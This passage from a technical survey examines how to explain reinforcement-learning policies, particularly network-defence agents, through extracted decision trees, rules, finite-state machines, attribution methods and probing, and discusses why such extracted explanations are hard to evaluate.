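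A tree's readability also depends on what its questions are about. *ReShap* (2026) printed trees for a lunar-landing task whose questions concern position, speed, angle and whether a leg touches the ground. For Atari games, the questions concern 16 features, labelled F₁ to F₁₆, that a neural network had extracted from the screen, so a reader would first have to work out what the features mean. CAGE 2 has an advantage here because each of its 52 bits belongs to a known machine. The printed trees also stop after three levels, while the paper's fidelity and return figures are for the full trees and so don't describe the printed ones.

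Pruning makes a tree smaller after training. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The size limit already had a price on harder tasks:

| Task | Average return of the network | Average return of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
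| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic think the size limit probably explains the losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, both simulated walking robots. Bastani and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their HalfCheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014, against 4,189 for a weaker network. On Lunar Lander the tree scored 84 points more than the network it copied, so it must behave quite differently from the network, even though the higher score is welcome in a replacement.

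Ringer and Tokic's best pruning method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree and accepts the removal only if that tree passes what they call a non-inferiority test. If the tree fails, the method splits the batch in half and tries again, so that it rejects only the harmful removals. A reviewer can use the record of accepted removals to see how each one affected the return.

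The test compares the pruned tree's average return with a moving threshold:

R_min = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Suppose the unpruned tree averages 200, the largest allowed drop Δ is 10, the absolute floor Φ is 160 and the ceiling Γ is 190. The first pruned tree must average at least 190. If it scores 192, the next must reach 182, and so on down to 160. Small losses can therefore accumulate until a fifth of the return is gone. The ceiling stops an unusually good run from setting an impossible standard. The test makes no allowance for chance, although returns vary widely between episodes. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the tree averaged 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 136.8 with 121 and 206.4 with 32. The standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 165, so some of the difference between these averages is probably noise.

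For a security team, the larger worry is that the branches for serious incidents may be removed first, because such incidents are rare and those branches get few visits. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are essential to the return, and the test is meant to protect those nodes. It would not protect a rarely visited branch that matters for an operational rule but has little effect on the return.

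### Rules and programs

A short list of rules may be easier to read than a tree, but usually covers less of the policy's behaviour. In *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to cross a grid of 25 squares without stepping in lava. It reached the goal in 97% of episodes. They recorded 1,500 test episodes and used an algorithm to search them for simple combinations of conditions that predicted the agent's next move. The conditions described the six squares in front of the agent, although the agent received an image of the whole grid.

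| Rule | Share of cases in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|
| Turn if there is lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn if there is a wall ahead | 58% |
| Turn right, rather than left, if the goal is on the right | 100% |
| Turn right, rather than left, if there is a wall on the left | 88% |

Overall, the rules were 80% accurate on whether the agent would turn and 84% accurate on which way. When there was a wall ahead, the agent walked into it 42% of the time, although a person reading the rule "turn if there is a wall ahead" would assume that it turned. Many of these cases may come from episodes in which the agent got stuck, because it could repeat the same useless move until time ran out. McCarthy and colleagues suggest using such rules as constraints, so that an agent that almost always avoids lava would have to avoid it every time.

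Readable rules can also fail to reproduce the behaviour they describe. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) extracted ten readable rules, mostly about empty spaces, bricks and red coins, from 50 episodes of a Mario-playing agent. An agent that followed these rules did not earn high returns.

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), Terra, Ahmed and colleagues measured this kind of failure. Their system answers questions put to an agent that adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, such as "When will you uptilt?" It uses a language model only to turn the question into a database query. The system converts each measurement into a level such as low or high, groups similar situations, and fills in a template with the conditions that each group shares. For example, it might answer that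 the agent tilts the antenna up when throughput is low and interference is below medium, among other conditions.

To test the explanations, Terra and colleagues turned them back into rules and let the rules choose the actions. If several rules applied, the system chose the action that the agent had taken most often under those conditions. If none applied, it used the nearest rule. With two levels per measurement, the rules for CartPole matched the agent's action about 73% of the time but earned about 17% of the best return. CartPole gives one point for each step that the pole stays up, and differing from the agent about a quarter of the time was enough to end most episodes early. More levels helped in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. With five levels, the rules matched the agent 92% of the time, and the car reached the top in some episodes. In the antenna task,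 the rules performed nearly as well as the agent.

A program can express behaviour that would take many branches in a tree. For example, a loop that examines every machine showing an alert replaces a separate set of questions for each machine. But there are so many possible programs that finding a good one is difficult. In the work that Saulières reviews, some researchers write a small programming language for the task and search only for programs close to the neural policy. Another method fits a tree whose questions can combine several inputs, then converts it into Python. Bastani and colleagues note that in one early study of programmatic policies, neural networks outperformed the programs even on cart-pole.

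### Policies with memory

A tree that receives only the current observation cannot copy a policy that uses memory. For example, a defender might ignore the first alert on a machine but restore the machine if the alert returns within five steps. The same observation then leads to two different actions, and the tree can give only one. Adding earlier observations to the tree's input can help, but ten steps of CAGE 2 already amount to 520 bits.

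A finite-state machine handles this directly. It has a fixed set of states, each with an action, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation. This form is called a Moore machine. The imaginary defender would need a "quiet" state, a few "one alert so far" states that count the steps, and a "restore" state. These are states of the defender's memory, not of the network it protects.

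Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) showed in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* how to extract a finite state machine from a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as its memory. They first run the policy and record its memory and the features it computes from each observation. They then train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features, to compress these records into codes whose elements are −1, 0 or 1 and to reconstruct the records from the codes. Next they insert both networks into the original policy, so that its memory and features pass through the codes. If this harms performance, they retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run the combined network, treat each distinct memory code as a state, record the transitions between states, and merge equivalent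 states.

They tested this on artificial problems where they knew what memory a good policy would need. After retraining where necessary, all but one of the policies with inserted codes performed perfectly, and the exception reached 98%. A machine with three memory states and ten kinds of observation achieved a perfect score on Atari Pong. The machines also showed that some Atari policies made no meaningful use of memory and that others ignored what was on the screen.

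A machine with three states is easy to draw but may not explain much. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that the merging step combines situations that look entirely different to a person, because it preserves only the machine's logic. They went back to the unmerged machines and simplified them while keeping the decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation. Then they removed all but one branch at each decision point and checked whether the score fell.

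Danesh and colleagues could remove every decision point in all seven Atari games without lowering the score. One Pacman machine scored 3,060 both with its 43 decision points and without them. The policies could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen because these versions of the games were deterministic. The merged machine for Pong had suggested that the policy reacts to the screen without memory, but the larger machine showed that it did not need the screen either. Maps of the pixels that influence a policy had not revealed this, and Danesh and colleagues warn that human guesses about why those pixels matter can be badly wrong.

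In Lunar Lander, by contrast, a machine with 1,426 states had 195 decision points, and 184 remained after pruning. Merging reduced it to 41 states but lowered its return from 180 to 165. Danesh and colleagues report that the method reaches its limits as problems become more random. Network defence is likely to be one of the harder cases, because alarms can be false and exploits can fail. Even so, a defender trained against one scripted attacker could have learned something close to a fixed routine, and removing decision points would be a good way to check. Work on extracting or learning such machines continues, as in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A POMDP is a decision problem with partial observability.

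A tree also leaves out what is likely to happen after each action. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an abstracted policy graph. Each node groups situations in which the policy takes the same action and the same inputs matter, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Such a graph might show that after analysing a server, a network defender restores it 20% of the time and otherwise returns to placing decoys. Building one requires a deterministic policy, an estimate of the value of each situation, and recorded transitions, which may come from training. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the graph's size grew only linearly while the number of possible situations grew exponentially. That test was computational and did not show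 whether people understand the graphs.

### Networks that change size

A policy that works on networks of any size is also hard to copy into a tree. The defenders in Nyberg and colleagues' trial used a framework called Vejde, which represents the computer network as a database of facts, such as which machines are connected and which machine an alert concerns. The neural network receives each machine's type, alerts and connections but not its name. If someone adds a machine, the database gains a few facts and the policy still works without retraining.

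Nyberg and colleagues tried to copy one of these policies into a decision tree. In their simple version, the tree's inputs were "fully grounded", meaning that each referred to a particular machine. They concluded that this tree did not fully represent the policy. An invented rule shows why. "Isolate any machine that is connected to one with an attempted break-in" takes one line and applies to every network, but a grounded tree has to test each pair of connected machines by name. For 37 machines, that could mean hundreds of tests, and the tree would not cover a 38th.

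What such a policy needs is a surrogate with variables, in which X can stand for any machine:

isolate(X) ← connected(X, Y), attempted_break-in(Y)

Nyberg and colleagues suggest that inductive logic programming, which learns such rules from examples, might extract a readable list or tree from their policy, but they did not try it. Memory would be less of an obstacle in their case, because the defenders have no memory of their own. Instead, the database stores past events and supplies them as part of the input.

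Using general actions can also reduce the problem. A tree copied from one of the TERLA defenders described earlier could use the same actions, such as re-imaging the most compromised machine, without naming any machine. Its questions would still need inputs that do not depend on machine names.

### Training a readable policy from the start

The alternative is to skip the neural network and learn a readable policy directly. Saulières counts 54 works that do this, compared with 34 on surrogates. Twenty of the 54 use hierarchical policies, in which a top-level policy chooses among subtasks and a separate policy carries out each one. Some of these are readable only at the top level, and researchers developed several for performance rather than readability. Another 12 works learn rules, 10 learn decision trees, and the rest learn graphs, equations or programs. Eight of the rule-learning works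 use rules with variables, the form needed for a computer network that changes size.

The usual objection to readable policies is that they perform worse, and there is some evidence for it. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with fitted Q iteration, which trains a tree directly from the task's rewards. On cart-pole, the directly trained tree reached a return of 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER's tree reached 200. Koul and colleagues could not train good finite-state machines for Atari from scratch, but they could extract them from trained networks. McCarthy and colleagues cite performance losses in earlier work as a reason to leave the policy unchanged and describe it afterwards.

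A three-node tree can balance the pole perfectly, and a three-state machine can play perfect Pong, so these readable forms are capable of representing good policies. Bastani and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain that neural networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, the difficulty is finding the right tree, and copying a trained network is one way to find it. However, the HalfCheetah results suggest that some policies do need very large trees.

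Newer training methods may have narrowed the gap. Saulières describes a 2019 method by Silva and colleagues that makes a tree's questions gradual during training, so that small adjustments can improve them as they do a neural network's weights. The method then converts the gradual questions into ordinary yes-or-no questions. The trees performed well compared with a standard neural network and, in a user study, were easier to interpret. However, Saulières again illustrates the method with cart-pole, which is a very small task compared with a network with 145 possible actions.

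A compliance check on a directly trained tree is a check on the defender itself, because the tree doesn't approximate another policy. The same is true if a team extracts a tree from a network and then runs the tree in place of the network. On the evidence so far, extraction seems more likely than direct training to produce a good tree, but the team would still need to measure how much return it lost by replacing the network.

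## Finding which inputs and internal features drive a decision

A surrogate approximately describes a whole policy. Attribution methods keep the original neural network and explain one decision at a time by scoring how much each input contributed to the chosen action. There are several ways to calculate these scores, and they can give different results.

### Removing an alert

Suppose a defender restores server 1 with probability 0.9 when the server's break-in alert is on. The analyst switches the alert off, leaves every other input unchanged and runs the policy network again. If the probability of Restore drops to 0.1, the alert's attribution is the difference, 0.8.

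A gradient takes less compute, because one backward pass through the network gives it for all inputs at once. It measures how fast the probability changes when an input changes slightly. But an alert in CAGE Challenge 2 is either 0 or 1, so the gradient describes a change that cannot happen, such as from 1 to 0.999. The gradient can be almost zero even when switching the alert off would change the action.

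Removal has trouble with duplicate evidence. Suppose two sensors watch server 1, and the defender restores it with probability 0.9 if either alert is on and 0.1 if neither is. When both are on, removing one changes nothing, so each gets an attribution of 0, although the two together explain the decision. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings among its members, deal with this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order:

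| Order | Change when alert A is added | Change when alert B is added |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +0.8 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | +0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In general, with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the policy knows only the inputs in C. The values always add up to the total change, here 0.8. With 52 bits there are far too many sets for an exact calculation, so analysts estimate the values by sampling, usually with a method called SHAP.

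The example treated an unknown alert as one that was off, but knowing that an alert is off is itself information. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) compare two better options in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. The first fills in the unknown inputs with values from other situations, regardless of the known inputs. This can create observations that the environment never produces, and the policy's response to those is hard to interpret. They prefer the second, which averages over situations that the policy encounters and that share the known values.

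The preferred option can credit an input that the policy ignores. In Beechey and colleagues' example, a vehicle follows the arrows on road signs that also show a distance. It meets only two junctions, and their signs show different distances, so the distance predicts the turn as well as the arrow does. The preferred option therefore gives each input a value of 0.25, while filling in values independently would give the distance zero. The same could happen with two security alerts that nearly always occur together, so an attribution is hard to interpret without knowing which option the analyst used.

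Beechey and colleagues also separate explanations of behaviour from explanations of outcomes. In their example, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the arrow influences which way the agent turns but not its return. Similarly, an input could determine whether a defender analyses a server before restoring it without affecting the defender's return.

Analysts often average attributions over many decisions to rank the inputs. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a controller for industrial air compressors, and also charts how each input contributed to single decisions.

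### Which inputs a CAGE 2 defender needs

Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, applied both removal and SHAP to a hierarchical defender for CAGE Challenge 2. At the fourth step, the defender's controller decides which attacker it is facing and hands over to a subagent trained against that attacker. They built two alternative subagents for the B-line attacker and one for the Meander attacker. They grouped the inputs into three types: the attacker's access to each machine, signs that the attacker had scanned a machine, and, for the B-line subagents, whether the defender's previous action had succeeded.

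The Meander subagent's average score over 100 steps was about −18 with all its inputs, −781 without the access information, and −45 without the scan information. Removing the result of the previous action lowered the two B-line subagents' scores from about −14 to −30 and from about −13 to −41. SHAP ranked that input last, so a low rank did not mean that a subagent could do without it. The paper is inconsistent about whether access or scan information matters more for one of the B-line subagents.

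Foley and colleagues conclude that the defenders "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts". The experiment supports the weaker claim that the defenders' performance depends on the access bits. A defender that had memorised which action goes with which pattern of bits would also perform far worse without those bits. It is also unclear what the SHAP values explain, because the chart captions describe effects on the reward but the axes show effects on the model's output.

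An attribution for a subagent's action also leaves out the controller's earlier choice of subagent. That choice matters a great deal here, since the B-line subagents averaged −145 and −270 when they faced Meander. It can be easy to explain. Foley and colleagues charted the attackers' first moves and found that an attacker that scans two different machines in the first four steps is Meander. A controller using this rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier learned controller, judged after four steps, was right in 77% of B-line episodes and in none of the Meander episodes.

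### Following preferences through training

The work above concerns a finished policy, but Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, followed simulated attackers as they learned in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, on networks of 12 to 500 machines. Their framework compares behaviour before and after the attacker has taken half the network. It also averages each action's value, Q(s, a), over the situations visited and tracks how the averages change. The averages were low and similar early in training, and later one action came to dominate. These averages can't explain a particular choice, because the action with the highest average may be a poor one in that situation.

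For an agent trained with PPO, which has no action values, they tracked the policy's entropy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. In the 500-machine network, entropy collapsed between episodes 19 and 25, while rewards were still improving. Rewards then fell, and the agent favoured the same action from episode 28 until training ended at episode 50. Goel and colleagues treat the collapse as the cause of the failure. The order of events fits that explanation, but a run in which they kept entropy high and rewards held up would be better evidence.

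Goel and colleagues compared agents trained with and without prioritised experience replay, a technique that reuses surprising experiences more often. In the two largest networks, agents trained with it earned less reward, and their prediction errors stayed high for longer. Goel and colleagues think the technique kept replaying experiences that were surprising but taught the agent little. They expect the same signals to work for defenders, but they tested only attackers and have not yet studied whether analysts find the explanations useful.

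### Testing the stories told from saliency maps

When a policy's input is an image, analysts usually show attributions as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps, mostly about Atari games. People tend to use the bright areas to explain the agent's behaviour, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked whether such explanations are true. Among 90 papers they found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

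Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game's state. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces a screen that the game would never show.

| Explanation suggested by the map | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent has learned to aim at a tunnel through the bricks | Moved the bricks, with the tunnel, sideways | The tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right |
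| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Froze, reset, randomised or counted down the score | The agent played worse, but the maps hardly changed |
| In Amidar, the agent looks out for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or farther away | Distance had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency |

The second result partly supports the saliency map, which highlighted the score, because the agent did depend on it. But the brightness gave almost no indication of how the agent would behave when the score was wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but should not serve as explanations on their own. They tested three hand-picked explanations on agents trained with one algorithm, so we can't estimate from their results how often such explanations fail in general.

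Their remedy is to state the explanation so that an experiment can refute it: certain things are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For a network defender, the claim might be that the alert on server 1 is salient because the policy has learned to recognise break-ins on servers, and so restores any server that shows one. The analyst can then stage the same break-in on server 2 and check whether the policy restores it. In CAGE Challenge 2, each machine has its own fixed bits in the observation, so a policy could easily have learned about one server and not another.

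Moving the intruder to server 2 may also change which machines it can reach next, and the defender may be responding to that. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention because it alters more than the experimenter intended. They also warn that repeated interventions would work badly on policies with memory.

Newer tests still show weaknesses in attribution methods. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined neural networks that plan vehicle routes. Changing the location with the highest attribution altered the decision in about half of the steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well on this test but highlighted different kinds of input, so passing it does not show which explanation is correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects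 of adjusting each feature. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effect and close to zero for its direction. Neither result comes from a network defender, but both are reasons to check an attribution by intervention before acting on it.

### Probing the network and then intervening

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent's internal activity instead of saliency maps, partly because they were concerned about subjective readings of such maps. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They wanted to know whether the agent had learned to plan even though it was model-free, meaning that nobody had given it an explicit model for predicting the results of its actions.

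They first chose two concepts that a planner would probably need. For each square of the board, the first is the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also take the value "never". They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each concept from the network's activity. A probe multiplies the activity g at a square by a learned vector wₖ for each class k and picks the class with the highest score.

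A successful probe could be working out the answer by itself from information about the board. As a comparison, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. But the network might still carry the information without using it, a point that *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) takes from earlier work on probes. To test for use, the researchers changed the activity directly:

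g′ = g + wₖ

The test levels had a short and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. The intervention added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. It counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The comparison runs used vectors from untrained, random probes.

| Layer of the network | Agent takes the long route: trained probe / random probe | Box takes the long route: trained probe / random probe |
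|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The random probes' success rates varied widely, but the trained probes did clearly better, especially in layer 3. The agent's decoded plan also changed to match the new route, and its plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait before moving. Together, these results are good evidence that the agent plans using these concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that steering alone is weaker evidence, because a vector that reliably changes behaviour may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the network does not normally use.

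A similar experiment seems feasible for a network defender. The simulator records whether the attacker has root on a server, so an analyst could train a probe for that fact and compare it with a probe that receives only the alerts. If the defender uses the concept as a person would expect, adding the "root" vector should make it switch from Remove to Restore.

Other recent interventions show that the frequency with which a policy uses a concept is a poor guide to the concept's importance. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts. Disabling the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while disabling another, active in 15%, lowered it by 48.2 points. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) studied a team of agents with partial observability and found that disabling a single concept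 reduced the win rate from 100% to zero, although the test covered only ten episodes.

Memory can be tested too. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports an agent that typically needed about 250 steps to settle into its solution. When it started with the memory it would have had after settling, it needed about 50. When only the parts of that memory that the analysis had marked as important were randomised, it again needed about 250.

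### Policy dissection in British defence research

Policy dissection starts from individual units in the network. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) introduced the method for simulated robots and vehicles. The researchers recorded a trained policy's neural activity alongside attributes of its movement and matched units to attributes. By activating the matched units, they could make a two-legged robot crouch, walk on tiptoe or do a back flip, although it had been trained only to move forward.

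Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme tried the idea on an agent that defends a computer network. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, reports that the team could extract the activity of the agent's neurons, estimate which neurons mattered for which actions, and infer the state of the environment as the agent perceived it. A defender has no speed or posture, so the team related neurons to observations and actions instead. These relationships are correlations. Revell does not report activating a neuron to see whether the defender's action changed, the step that made the robot results convincing.

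The most interesting finding is that neurons in the later part of the network did not encode every observation, and Revell asks whether the agent keeps everything it needs. This could be decisive for a security team, because if a memoryless policy discards the only input showing whether someone has saved the evidence, its choice to use Restore cannot depend on that information.

### A reason for one action

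A compliance check on a trace can show that a defender isolated a machine when a rule forbade it. Attribution can help explain why, which the team needs to know to correct the policy. For example, Nyberg and colleagues suspected that one of their learned defenders was reacting to alerts on connected machines. An analyst could delete those alerts from the recorded observations and see whether the defender still shuts the machines down.

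The reason for an action also matters when the action is correct. Suppose a defender analyses a server before every Restore, as a rule requires. If changing the result of the analysis never changes what the defender does next, it may only be following a fixed routine, and the analysis serves no purpose.

A rule such as "never restore a server before saving its evidence" applies to every observation, but an attribution describes the policy's response to only one. Imagine a defender that follows this rule except when three particular alerts are on together. In any observation where at most one of them is on, switching a single alert on or off doesn't change the defender's behaviour, so all three appear irrelevant. Shapley values consider combinations of inputs, but the averaging that Beechey and colleagues prefer gives this combination no weight if the three alerts never came on together in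 the recorded episodes.

Mechanisms found inside a network have the same limit. Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban network on 8-by-8 boards. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analysed how another Sokoban network builds its plans and tested that network on a 40-by-40 board. The plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed to solve the level.

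## Why an extracted policy is hard to evaluate

A team that has copied its defender's policy into a decision tree or a list of rules can judge the copy in four ways. Fidelity is the share of situations in which the copy chooses the same action as the policy. Return is the reward the copy earns when it runs in the policy's place. Size stands in for the effort of reading the copy. Predictability is how well someone who has read the copy can predict what the policy will do in a new situation. These measures often conflict, and there is no agreed threshold on any of them for a good enough copy.

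### Measures that disagree

High fidelity can hide the fact that a copy gets one action wrong every time. If a defender restores a machine on 2% of steps and monitors the network on the rest, a copy that always monitors has a fidelity of 98%. One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each action and average the results. Terra and colleagues, whose system turns textual explanations back into rules, report both measures for the MountainCar task. When each measurement was divided into two levels, the rules matched the agent in 87.9% of situations, but the average across actions was 62.7%. With five levels, both figures were about 92%.

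Higher fidelity does not reliably bring a higher return either. In the antenna task, the rules that matched the agent least often earned the most:

| Rules | Number of conditions | Fidelity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, two levels | 17.0 | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New method, two levels, tuned to remove contradictions | 16.8 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New method, six levels, tuned for fidelity | 20.0 | 80.2% | 10.10 |
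| New method, six levels, no tuning | 21.4 | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Original neural network | – | – | 11.08 |

The differences in reward are small, and some may be due to chance. But on average across Terra and colleagues' tasks, tuning for fidelity made the explanations longer and left more conditions that appeared under two different actions, and tuning to remove those contradictions lowered the return.

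Return is a weak test of whether an extracted copy describes the policy accurately, because a copy can earn as much as the policy while acting differently. Ringer and Tokic's Lunar Lander tree earned far more than the network it came from. High agreement with the policy is not enough either, since the invented tree agreed with its policy 99% of the time but was wrong in the one situation that mattered.

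Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's size by counting its leaves, and they acknowledge that they have not checked this count against what people understand. They also cite an earlier argument that a larger tree can be easier to read than a smaller one if its questions are about things the reader knows.

### Testing with readers and without them

The direct way to measure predictability is to let people study a description of the policy, then show them new situations and ask what the policy will do. In the user studies described earlier, participants mostly did other tasks, such as judging which of two agents was stronger or identifying what an agent prioritised. Someone could do well at these tasks without being able to predict individual actions.

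A prediction test also needs a baseline. Remove made up about 56% of Cardiffuni's actions in CAGE Challenge 2, so a participant who always answered "Remove" would be right more than half the time. A better test would use situations in which the defender's action varies.

People's preferences cannot replace such a test. Terra and colleagues cite research in which people preferred text to graphics regardless of expertise, and other research in which textual explanations led people to rely too much on an AI system.

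User studies are also expensive, and their results depend on the participants and the tasks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a way to measure interpretability without human subjects. It is based on simulatability, or how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. They use the time a computer needs to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

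Two policies that take about as long to read can differ greatly in how much of each is used to choose an action. A linear policy for CAGE Challenge 2 would score each of the 145 actions by multiplying each of the observation's 52 bits by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. It would have 7,685 numbers, all of which are used at every step. A balanced tree with 8,191 questions is about as long to read, but it uses only 13 of them to choose an action.

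The comparison is fair only if every policy is in the same form. Kohler and colleagues "unfold" each policy into plain Python that runs its operations one at a time, without the shortcuts that software libraries use for large arrays. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games into roughly 40,000 simpler policies: linear policies, small neural networks, ordinary decision trees, and trees whose tests combine several inputs. They report that the two measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equation-based models. More interpretable policies did not always get lower returns, and no type of policy had the best balance of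 interpretability and return on every task.

This makes it easy to compare many candidates, but it ignores what the features mean. A computer takes as long to answer a question about an unnamed feature as one about root access on a server. The agreement with user studies also gives only limited support, because it concerns broad rankings of model types, and one of the works cited for those rankings is a position paper on classification models, which do not act over time. It does not show that the measurements would correctly rank two trees copied from the same defender.

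### No correct answer to compare with

Terra and colleagues point out that a correct explanation is rarely available for comparison, and that human judges are prone to bias. Fidelity is the closest to an exception, because an analyst can always run the policy to see which action it takes. But a tree can match the policy's actions without using the same reasons. If two alerts always occurred together in the recorded episodes, a tree could test either one and reach 100% fidelity. The analyst would learn which alert the policy uses only when one occurred without the other. In the saliency-map experiments described earlier, the explanations also seemed plausible until someone changed the game.

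One partial remedy is to test the extraction method on a defender whose rules are known. An analyst could write a defender by hand, train a network to imitate it perfectly, extract a tree from the network and check whether the tree matches the original rules. Koul and colleagues did something close to this with artificial problems that required a known amount of memory. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a learned defender, but passing is not enough, because a learned policy is probably messier than anything a person would write.

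### One policy or many

Anyone who measures fidelity also assumes that there is a single, fixed policy to copy. If a stochastic policy gives its most likely action in some situation a probability of 0.7, even the best deterministic tree will match the executed action only 70% of the time in that situation.

Copying only a policy's most likely action may produce a much worse defender. KEEP, the CAGE Challenge 4 defender introduced earlier, averaged −187.32 when Rice and colleagues sampled its actions from its probabilities. When it always took the most likely action in the same 100 scenarios, it averaged −552.22. A tree with perfect fidelity to the most likely action would therefore copy a version of KEEP that loses about three times as much as the one people normally run.

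Random draws also make a single set of episodes unreliable. Rice and colleagues arrived at the 88.9% figure mentioned earlier by running KEEP through the same 100 scenarios four times, changing only the random numbers behind its choices. Scores within a scenario had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the standard deviation between scenarios was 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from the policy's own draws, including the attacker's and users' reactions to them, is

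59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

A few extreme episodes raise this figure, which falls to 72.0% without the five most variable ones. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard. An analyst who counts a rare behaviour in one set of 100 episodes should expect a different count in the next.

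Retraining with the same method can produce policies with very different scores. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's published training code and trained it from scratch with three random seeds. After the same amount of training, the three versions averaged −317, −219 and −190, compared with −191 for the released version. Rice and colleagues compared only scores, not behaviour, but policies with scores that far apart almost certainly behave differently. A tree extracted from one version therefore describes that version, not the training method.

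A description of a policy can remain true when the attacker changes but stop being useful. Rice and colleagues wrote a more aggressive attacker, called Wrecker, which reaches root access faster and spends more of its time disrupting services. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116, but its number of Restores per episode barely changed, from 77.1 to 74.0. The description "it restores a machine about 75 times per episode" fits both cases, so it doesn't show that KEEP does much worse against Wrecker.

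### Common faults in the research

Many papers on security agents give readers no way to tell how typical the trained policy was. McFadden and colleagues searched for papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, found 1,603 and narrowed them to 66 by topic and by the standing of the venue or the number of citations. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls. When the evidence was ambiguous, they gave the milder rating. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. These five matter most for extraction:

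| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present | Not present |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 57.6% | 9.1% | 33.3% |
| No demonstration that the policy had stopped changing before training ended | 42.4% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Missing settings for the learning algorithm or network | 31.8% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| Partial observability ignored | 30.3% | 30.3% | 39.4% |
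| Improvement may come from the environment's design rather than the policy | 22.7% | 27.3% | 50.0% |

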